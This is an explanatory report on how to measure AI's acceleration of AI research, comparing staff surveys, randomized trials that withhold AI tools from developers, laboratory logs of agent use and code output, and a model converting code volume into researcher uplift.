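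People who mistake speed for value give answers that are too high. METR's medians were 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, which suggests that this mistake alone can inflate an answer by 50 percent or more. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents have often reported how long their current tasks would take without AI, which corresponds to Ana's 2.5.

The main reason for the gap is work like Ana's dashboard. METR gives the more extreme example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long without AI, or 120 hours, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours. The academic can then report a speedup of 3.9, even if the website hardly matters and AI made no difference to the other 36 hours. METR was surprised that the gap between its speed and value answers wasn't larger.

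Researchers' answers can also be too low. AI sometimes enables a valuable project that a person couldn't have done without it, and comparing task times can miss that. A survey of individuals also misses research that AI agents do largely on their own, as well as gains from reorganizing a company around them. These omissions should matter more as agents become more independent.

Another error is to treat a gain in labor as a gain in AI progress. This overstates progress, and the error grows with the uplift. Researchers can make this mistake when they answer, as at least two seem to have done in the AI Futures Project's survey, and so can readers who treat a staff poll as an estimate of how fast AI is improving.

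Heavy users are more likely to answer, and they report larger gains. METR found higher value uplift among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took the survey, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR paid most participants, at an average of $200, which would have helped draw in people with less interest in the subject, but with such a low response rate the sample could still be far from typical. Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 for one of its earlier models, with a few very high answers pulling up the average. Both figures are for power users, so they don't describe the company's whole staff.

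Most of METR's respondents also work outside frontier laboratories. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expected such people to report larger speedups than frontier researchers, because their work depends less on compute and more often involves starting projects from scratch. This would make METR's figures too high for researchers at AI companies, unless the companies' better internal models speed up their researchers enough to offset the difference.

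Working for an AI company can bias people's answers in either direction, depending on what the survey is for. Employees have reasons to believe in their company's product, and they may want to look like skilled users of it. The *Claude at Work Survey* began by asking for the respondent's name. In a reply to the Redwood Research essay on LessWrong, one commenter complained of a long history of very smart AI company employees subjectively reporting that their next model changes everything. But when a high answer could trigger stricter safety measures, as in February 2026, employees have a reason to answer low.

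An unclear baseline can also bias answers in either direction. One of the options in the *Claude at Work Survey* was "I get less done than before", with no indication of when "before" was. A person who compares today's tools with last year's will understate the gain over having no AI, and someone who has forgotten how to work without AI may overstate it. This was less of a problem for METR's respondents, who on average had been programming for 12 years and using AI for it for only 19 months.

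METR's own employees reported lower value gains than any other group in its survey. They may know METR's trial results and have corrected for them, or they may have overcorrected. Their work might also be less suited to AI, or they might find it harder to shift their time to tasks where AI helps most. METR tentatively thinks that knowing about the trials made the employees' answers more accurate. If so, everyone else's answers are too high, and a short explanation at the top of the form might reduce the overestimate.

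METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) provides some independent evidence on how much AI helps its staff. An AI judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do each task by hand. The seven saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their true uplift, which it thinks is substantially lower. METR's staff could therefore give low answers about value despite very large time savings on particular tasks. An employee elsewhere who mainly remembered such tasks could honestly report a 10.

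### Who should answer

Most of these errors don't average out. If 130 people misread a question the same way, their median is just as wrong as one person's answer. So in the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt cared less about getting an unbiased sample than about finding employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in forecasting. Greenblatt thought carefully collecting the views of employees, managers and leaders was one of the best ways to estimate researcher uplift, particularly for models the public can't use.

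There is a good case for asking insiders, because they know how long their projects used to take, which models they use, and where work gets stuck. For an unreleased model, an outsider who distrusts their numbers may have only extrapolations from older models. But insiders who are keen on AI forecasting may share a theory about how fast things should be going, and report that theory rather than what they have observed. Publishing their reasoning along with their numbers would at least let others check for this.

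Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess in April was an uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. By Greenblatt's formulas, an uplift of 1.55 makes overall progress 18 percent faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

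In November, METR found a much larger effect: Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. The finding suggests that knowledgeable skeptics had discounted the staff's reports too heavily, and that a high self-report is better evidence of a large speedup than of its exact size, for which it is weak evidence. It doesn't vindicate the April poll, because the models improved a great deal in the following months and METR's estimate is itself uncertain.

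### What a better survey would ask

METR's main advice to AI companies is to define the quantity carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about the gains of employees in general. They are closer to decisions about how much to spend on AI tools, and may be less attached to a flattering view of their own work. A questionnaire that takes up these suggestions, along with those of Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, could include questions like these:

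1. Suppose that last month you had no AI assistant newer than 2022, but could still run experiments on current models. How many months would you have needed to produce equally valuable work?
2. How much of last month's work would nobody have done without AI, and how valuable was it compared with the rest?
3. Suppose the whole company lost its AI assistants but kept all its chips. How many months would it need to match last month's progress on algorithms?
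4. How did you get from your answer about your own work to your answer about the company?

The question about the company's progress asks for the progress multiplier directly. A respondent's explanation would show whether they had allowed for the limited supply of chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said they would correct the numbers less if they could restrict the sample to people whose reasoning showed they understood this step.

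For questions about risk, METR wants neutral titles and a way to enter any percentage, or at least an option for a chance below 1 percent. Companies should also describe how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had. Greenblatt asks companies to publish the questions and how long people spent answering, and to say so if they don't take the result very seriously. Ideally, a third party would run the same survey at several companies, to make the answers comparable and reduce some of the pressure on employees.

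METR also wants to survey the same people again. Its median respondent expected an uplift of 2.5 in March 2027, and it would be useful to compare that forecast with what respondents report then, although a match would only show that their impressions had changed as they expected. To make people think harder about what AI is worth to them, METR suggests telling them that they may lose their AI tools for a month, depending on their answers about pay, and then taking the tools away from some of them.

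## Trials that withhold AI tools

In a controlled trial, experimenters withhold AI tools for some of the work and measure how long all of it takes, so nobody has to imagine working without AI.

Experimenters have to choose at random which tasks go without AI. Suppose Ana, the researcher in the earlier example, uses AI for plots, which are quick anyway, and writes difficult training code by hand. Her AI-assisted tasks will take less time than her other tasks even if AI doesn't help at all. If the experimenters flip a coin for each task instead, each hard task is equally likely to end up in either group, whatever Ana thinks of AI. One group can still get more of the hard tasks by luck, but this matters less as the number of tasks grows, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck could plausibly produce.

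Experimenters can randomly assign AI access by person or by task. If they assign it by task, they can compare each person's work with AI to the same person's work without it. Differences in skill between people then matter much less, so a small group of participants can be enough.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 contributions. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

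Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything that would take more than about two hours. After they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Otherwise, they had to avoid all generative AI but could still use search engines. After finishing a task, they submitted the code to their project, usually for a colleague to review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported their total working time. They typically recorded their screens.

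When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, so METR gave the developers some live training.

Earlier experiments found that AI made developers 21 to 56 percent faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Studies of real work mostly counted lines of code or changes submitted, and both can rise without anyone getting more done. METR's trial used real tasks, which developers listed before each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so nobody could inflate the gain by splitting AI-assisted work into more tasks.

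The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast stands in for the difficulty of the task. It can't bias the comparison, because developers made it before they knew which way the coin would fall. Using logarithms makes β a proportional effect, so that a saving of 10 percent counts equally on a short task and a long one. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

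Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. That is a task speedup of 0.84 (1/1.19). Dividing the average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent, but the tasks where AI was allowed were by chance somewhat harder, and the 19 percent estimate uses the forecasts to correct for this.

The interval only just excludes zero. It mainly accounts for chance in which tasks were assigned AI, and 16 developers is a small sample. When Becker and colleagues used a method that also accounts for chance in which developers were chosen, the interval became somewhat wider.

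### What the developers believed

Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. Both the experts and the developers expected AI to save time, and the developers still believed it had after the trial.

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
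| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could often tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even though they had been recording their own working times.

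The screen recordings suggest why the slowdown was hard to notice. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, which people think of as work, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and checking its output. They also spent somewhat more time idle. Some found working with AI less tiring, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial, so they presumably got some benefit from it other than speed.

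The developers overestimated their task speedup by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25/0.84). If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor in April 2026, their reported uplift of 4 would be about 2.7. But nobody has measured whether people misjudge a large gain by the same factor as a small one. The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, which is a good reason to distrust small reported gains but a weaker reason to dismiss a reported uplift of 4 or 12.

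### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complicated, which made the AI perform worse. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions in Cursor, and most said they often had to make major changes to its code. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

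The result held up under checks for flaws in the experiment. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was prohibited. Those who finished every task they had committed to took 21 percent longer when AI was allowed. Measuring time by the length of the screen recordings instead of by developers' reports made almost no difference.

Lack of practice is harder to rule out. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25 percent faster with AI, which suggested that skilled users might benefit. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and counting both reduces the apparent gain to roughly zero.

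These findings apply to the tools of early 2025. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, and they typically worked alongside a single AI agent instead of handing whole tasks to several. Becker and colleagues thought that more reliable models could speed up even these developers, and that AI might already help substantially on small new projects. Such projects are probably more like a research experiment than a ten-year-old codebase is.

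### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) gives the estimates and warns that the data are unreliable.

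| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thought AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

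The main problem was that more developers refused to take part, because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their tasks. Those who refused probably included the people AI helped most, so the estimates are too low for developers as a whole.

Between 30 and 50 percent of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Leaving out such tasks also makes the estimated speedup too low, even for the developers who took part.

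METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but the lower pay probably contributed, since people want more money for work they find tedious. One developer compared working without AI again to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the tasks that were hardest to do without AI, the completed ones would make unaided work look faster than it was, and the trial would understate the benefit of AI.

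Time had also become difficult to measure, because a developer who hands a task to an AI agent may work on something else while waiting, or run several agents at once. If the developer reports the whole period from start to finish, the AI-assisted task looks slower than it was. If they report only the minutes spent typing prompts, they may leave out time spent thinking about the task while doing something else. METR judged the times unreliable for developers who worked this way.

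Two other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Others had started choosing tasks that suited AI, and a large time saving on such a task may be worth little, as with Ana's dashboard. People who are used to AI may also have become slower without it, in which case a trial would overstate how much faster they are than if they had never had it.

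### How far selection lowers the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI. AI saves only 5 minutes on each of seven tasks. The other three take 24 minutes each with AI, a fivefold speedup. All ten tasks would take 20 hours without AI and about 14.6 hours with it, a task speedup of 1.37.

If the developer submits only the seven ordinary tasks, the trial compares 14 hours without AI to 13.4 hours with it, a task speedup of 1.04, which matches METR's estimate for its new developers. More tasks of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Assigning tasks by coin flip doesn't correct the error either, because the developer has already removed the three best tasks.

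The table shows what the true task speedup would be if a trial measured 1.04 on the tasks it received.

| Share of work held back (in hours without AI) | AI doubles speed on it | Five times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 1.72 | 1.89 |

The result depends more on how much work developers hold back than on whether AI makes that work five or ten times as fast. METR knows what share of developers held work back, but not how much of their work they held back. It thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

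In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of this selection in METR's public data. AI reduced task time by about 6 percent over the whole sample, by 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25 percent.

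TFD then assumed that the sample was missing half of the tasks and half of the developers, and that AI would have helped the missing ones about as much as it helped those that gained most in the sample. This raised the estimated saving to 20 percent, or a task speedup of 1.25. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large effect, and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because it is extrapolated from tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, whereas the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a saving of 90 percent.

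A task speedup of 1.25 would make overall AI progress only about 4 percent faster. The calculation used for Ana's laboratory converts it to a researcher uplift of 1.12 and a progress multiplier of 1.06. The highest speedup in the table, 1.89, would make overall progress only 13 percent faster. These conversions assume that AI helped researchers at AI companies as much as it helped open-source developers, which neither trial tested.

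### Trials on research tasks

Nobody has published a large trial comparing machine-learning research done with current AI to research done without AI, but two small experiments from 2026 study tasks closer to research than those in METR's software trials.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) timed five of their own researchers as they tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each researcher attempted five papers with an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and five without. The order of the tasks was random, and no one worked on a paper they had already seen while the group was choosing papers.

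Working without AI took 2.11 times as long as working with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because everyone had to stop after three hours. Five of the 25 attempts without AI reached that limit, and none of the attempts with AI did.

The ratio also understates how much labor the agent saved. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did everything after the initial setup on its own. That time still counted, although the person could have been doing something else or supervising agents on several papers. But reproducing a paper from existing code is a narrow part of research. The agent helped most with installing software and running code, and Nadgir and colleagues had no independent way to check whether the results were right.

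The other experiment used a task closer to an AI company's own work. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model. Everyone used AI, but they were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours, not counting time spent waiting for an agent.

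Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast as the older one did. The speedup over having no AI could be much larger.

Comparing two models avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up, because nobody has to work without AI. A series of such comparisons could in principle give the speedup over working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast as people with some older model, and those people were 1.2 times as fast as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 would be 3.2 times as fast as people without AI (1.8 × 1.5 × 1.2). Only the 1.8 was actually measured, and in a longer chain the errors would multiply along with the speedups.

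The time people need to match a result can also exaggerate the difference between two models. People usually find the easiest ways to speed up a script first, and after several hours they may be working hard for tiny gains. A slightly better final result can then correspond to hours of work. It would therefore help to know how much faster the scripts became, as well as how long people took to speed them up.

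### Other designs

METR's pilot is a fixed-task experiment, one of the replacements METR proposed after its follow-up went wrong. If the experimenters choose the task, developers can't hold back the ones they would hate to do without AI. The drawback is that the experimenters may choose an unrepresentative task. A task with a clear score and a known starting point is easy to grade, but AI is also likely to be unusually good at it.

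Another proposal is to run shorter, more intensive trials and pay people more. Someone who would refuse to give up AI for half of their work over several months might agree to do so for a day. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a version of this in industry. A company set aside two full days for its robot programmers, who split into two groups. On the first day, one group worked without AI in the morning and with it in the afternoon, and the other group did the opposite. Over the two days, each programmer did every type of task both with and without AI, and each task had a time limit. This design guards against bias from people being fresher in the morning, but a task that fits into half a day can't be very much like a research project.

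Experimenters could also randomize by person, giving some people AI for everything and others none. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, and those with AI could reorganize their week around it. But even more people would refuse to take part if they might lose AI completely. The trial would need many more participants, because some people are much faster than others with or without AI.

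METR's remaining plans, none of which involve withholding AI, are to study records of how developers work, write better questionnaires, and test what agents can do on their own.

Experimenters should take care with the word "uplift", whichever design they choose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement before anyone has measured one. METR's first trial, for example, found a slowdown. Clear definitions are becoming more important because, according to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), studies of this kind increasingly inform decisions about AI deployment, governance and safety.

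Trials can also be too slow. Drawing on lessons from a biology trial, METR (2026) notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into the time between commercial model releases. A careful trial of one model may finish only after its users have moved on to the next.

### What a working trial would still miss

AI companies would have to withhold AI from their own researchers to measure its effect on them, and the resulting delay grows as AI improves. If AI makes people four times as fast, ten tasks that take 10 hours with AI take 25 hours when half of them have to be done without it. With a twelvefold speedup, ten such tasks take 65 hours. A company with close competitors has little reason to accept such a delay, although it could shorten it by withholding AI from only a small, random share of tasks. Outsiders often can't run the trial for the company because the models are unreleased.

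METR's tasks were meant to take two hours or less, whereas a research project can last for months. A trial of short tasks would miss two possible effects of AI on longer projects. AI-written code that nobody fully understands might slow down later work. AI might also help more on a long project than on its individual parts, for instance by letting a researcher try three approaches at once and drop the two that fail.

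This kind of trial also leaves out AI's effect on the choice of what to research. People write their task lists before the coin flip, so AI can change how quickly they finish a task but not whether the task was a good idea. Outside the trial, AI might help a researcher find a more promising experiment, or lead them to spend a year on easy experiments that produce nothing useful. Either would affect the progress multiplier without changing the measured task speedup.

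Finally, METR's trials counted only the time of the person doing the task. If Ana finishes an hour sooner with AI but her colleague needs an extra hour to review the code, the measured speedup rises even though the laboratory saves no time overall.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in data from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in firms that had the tools with changes in firms that didn't yet, without withholding AI from anyone. Coding productivity rose, but firms' software output didn't rise in proportion. With AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

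Their method assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Random assignment would have made that assumption much easier to defend. But the method covers whole companies, including the reviewers, over long periods, and no one had to give up AI.

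## Records of work inside the laboratories

AI companies already keep detailed logs of how their researchers work, and an analyst can study these logs without asking anyone to stop using AI. A company can measure how much code its staff merge into the shared codebase, how many experiments they run, and how many hours and how much money AI agents use. With more effort, it can estimate how often the agents succeed at the tasks people give them.

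These records cover real research with the newest models, including unreleased ones. Analysts usually compare them with records from earlier years, when the company had fewer chips and different staff and projects. They also have to judge how much more research a higher count represents. For example, agent hours could quadruple because agents do four times as much useful work or because they take longer to fail.

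The fullest public accounts are OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and the company's November report with the same main title. The November report lists lines of code and experiments among the "outputs" of research. Researchers do produce these, but a laboratory can write a lot of code and run many experiments without finding an improvement for its next model.

### Agent hours and spending

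By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organization. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people did. Fortune (2026) cited the figure as one of several striking details of how AI is helping to accelerate OpenAI's research, but it measures only how long agents run. Since 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, one agent per researcher running nonstop would produce nearly the same number. Hours an agent spends repeating a failed fix also count the same as hours spent solving a problem.

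The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures from the November report. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives the figure for the heaviest use, up to $23,000 a day.

| Measure | Mid-August | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |
| Median researcher's agent use per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
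| Heavy users' agent use per day | Over $7,000 (90th percentile) | Up to $23,000 |

The dollar figures use OpenAI's public prices, which are probably higher than its own costs. They also depend on the model used. If researchers give the same work to a model that costs four times as much, spending quadruples. In the September chart, median spending stayed near $150 a day from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Researchers' productivity is unlikely to have quadrupled in those weeks.

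OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative is having no agents at all, this respondent values six people with agents as much as ten without, which is equivalent to multiplying the staff by 1.67. Even if we treat this gain as researcher uplift, which overstates the uplift, Greenblatt's formulas imply that overall AI progress is only 22 percent faster. The answers are opinions, with the same problems as other surveys, but they suggest a much smaller gain than the counts of hours and dollars do.

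### Success on delegated tasks

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

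The November report estimates how often agents finished without help. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

OpenAI warns that researchers were delegating a different mix of tasks by October, so these numbers may overstate how much the agents improved. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running trained models. If researchers at first delegated only inference coding, then switched 40 percent of their delegated tasks to training-run checks, the success rate would rise from 25 to 47 percent with no improvement in the agents. Learning what to delegate is a real benefit too, but it stops raising the success rate once people have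 learned it.

Doubling an agent's success rate can also raise the task speedup by much less than a factor of two. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and that briefing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23 percent, the average task takes 2.56 hours of the person's time, a speedup of 1.17. At 46 percent, it takes 1.87 hours, a speedup of 1.6. The true gain is larger if failed attempts produce something useful, and smaller if checking the work takes longer or the agent's mistakes go unnoticed.

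Such mistakes seem to be common. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. They said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important insights for pretraining the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

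### More code, but how many more experiments?

Counting experiments measures progress more directly than counting code, because a laboratory has to test an idea before using it. In September, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number had risen along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown significantly, and that alone would allow more experiments.

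LessWrong user Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) read the November charts as showing about 8 times as much code per contributor, while experiments per researcher had almost leveled out. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against METR's finding that AI assistance had sped up progress at Anthropic, because a rival with models nearly as good should see a similar gain.

We would expect the number of experiments to stay flat if chips are the main constraint. Researchers with better tools can still choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting a run, and get more out of the results, so progress could speed up without more experiments. But the chart suggests that most of the extra code isn't going into extra experiments, so it would be a mistake to treat an eightfold increase in code as an eightfold increase in research.

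Some savings don't appear in either count. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance fell. The engineers who used to answer questions can work on other things. METR's trials timed only the person doing a task, so they would not have measured this benefit.

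### Anthropic's code count

The amount of code that contributors at Anthropic merged per person per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. It rose to 2.5 times that level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026, and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, compared with a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

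The share of code written by AI, like other fractions of work done by AI, is a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 percent of the code. Code per person is more informative, since it would not change if AI replaced typing without saving time. Anthropic still calls the figure of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

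Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can affect the rate. The figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46 percent because the two companies chose different tasks and defined success differently.

Anthropic also used its session records to study Claude's judgment. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions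 were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

### From 8 times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa used Anthropic's code count to estimate researcher uplift in July 2026. Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If people spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and they now produce M times as much code and the same amount of everything else, the Cobb-Douglas version of the model gives

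researcher uplift = M^β

With half of the time spent on coding, β is 0.5, and the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is exactly 1. Other values give almost the same answer, although the earlier formula for researcher uplift depended heavily on σ. That formula starts from the task speedup on coding, and this one starts from the amount of code people actually produced, which also reflects how they divided their time:

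M = task speedup on coding × (coding time now / coding time before AI)

Suppose that code is a poor substitute for other work, with σ at 0.5. As coding gets faster, other work limits researchers' progress, so they cut coding from half of their time to 17 percent. To produce 8 times as much code in about a third of the time, they must be coding 23 times as fast, but the extra code is worth little to them.

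If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they raise coding to 83 percent of their time instead. They need to code only 4.8 times as fast to reach the same output, and each extra piece of code is worth more. In the table, extra code is worth less where the coding speedup is larger, so the uplift stays between 2.6 and 3.1.

| σ | Task speedup on coding | Share of time on coding now | Researcher uplift |
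|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa uses the same table to argue that σ is at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that researchers had almost stopped coding and had become implausibly fast at it. At σ = 0, code output couldn't have risen eightfold, because researchers would never want more than twice as much code as before.

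The agreement between the rows is partly luck. Kwa shows that, for σ near 1, the change in uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0, making the method much less precise.

The result also depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, than on σ. Kwa set β to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, but is substantially uncertain about it. The uplift would be 1.9 if β were 0.3 and 4.3 if it were 0.7.

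### Separating low-stakes from high-stakes code

This calculation treats all code alike, but AI probably helps more with a plotting script than with code that controls a large training run. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. In this model, the two kinds are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

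For example, a team might spend half its coding time on low-stakes code and half on high-stakes code, and write 50 lines of each per day. To reach 800 lines a day, it would have to write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. It would then produce about 590 low-stakes lines and 210 high-stakes lines. Because most of the increase is in the less useful kind, the code would be worth 6.2 times as much as before, rather than 8 times as much. The square root of 6.2 gives an uplift of 2.5.

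If low-stakes code used to take up between 30 and 90 percent of coding time, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible because a lower share would require an even more extreme speedup on low-stakes code, and a higher one would leave almost no time for the careful coding that large experiments need.

### Wordy code and unnecessary code

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same task. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95 percent interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. Splitting the code by stakes then gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1.

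Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of 2. By the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times its old level, AI already wrote most of the code. Later models don't seem to be much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. But people who produce code faster than they can read it may stop removing unnecessary lines, and wordiness could then keep growing. Anthropic could check by having an AI shorten samples of old and new code as much as possible without changing what the programs do, then comparing how much is left.

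Code like Ana's dashboard, which nobody would have written by hand, also inflates the count. Kwa suggests such code might be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code. If half of the eightfold output is worth a tenth as much as the rest, the total is worth 4.4 times the old output (4 + 0.4), and the uplift is 2.1. In the model, extra code is already worth less than the first lines, so this further reduction is justified only if researchers write more low-value code than the model predicts.

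If people spend their time sensibly, the code they produce with AI has some minimum value. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a dashboard that would have taken 25 hours by hand must think the dashboard is worth at least one hour of ordinary coding. Each of those 25 hours is therefore worth at least 4 percent of an hour of normal work.

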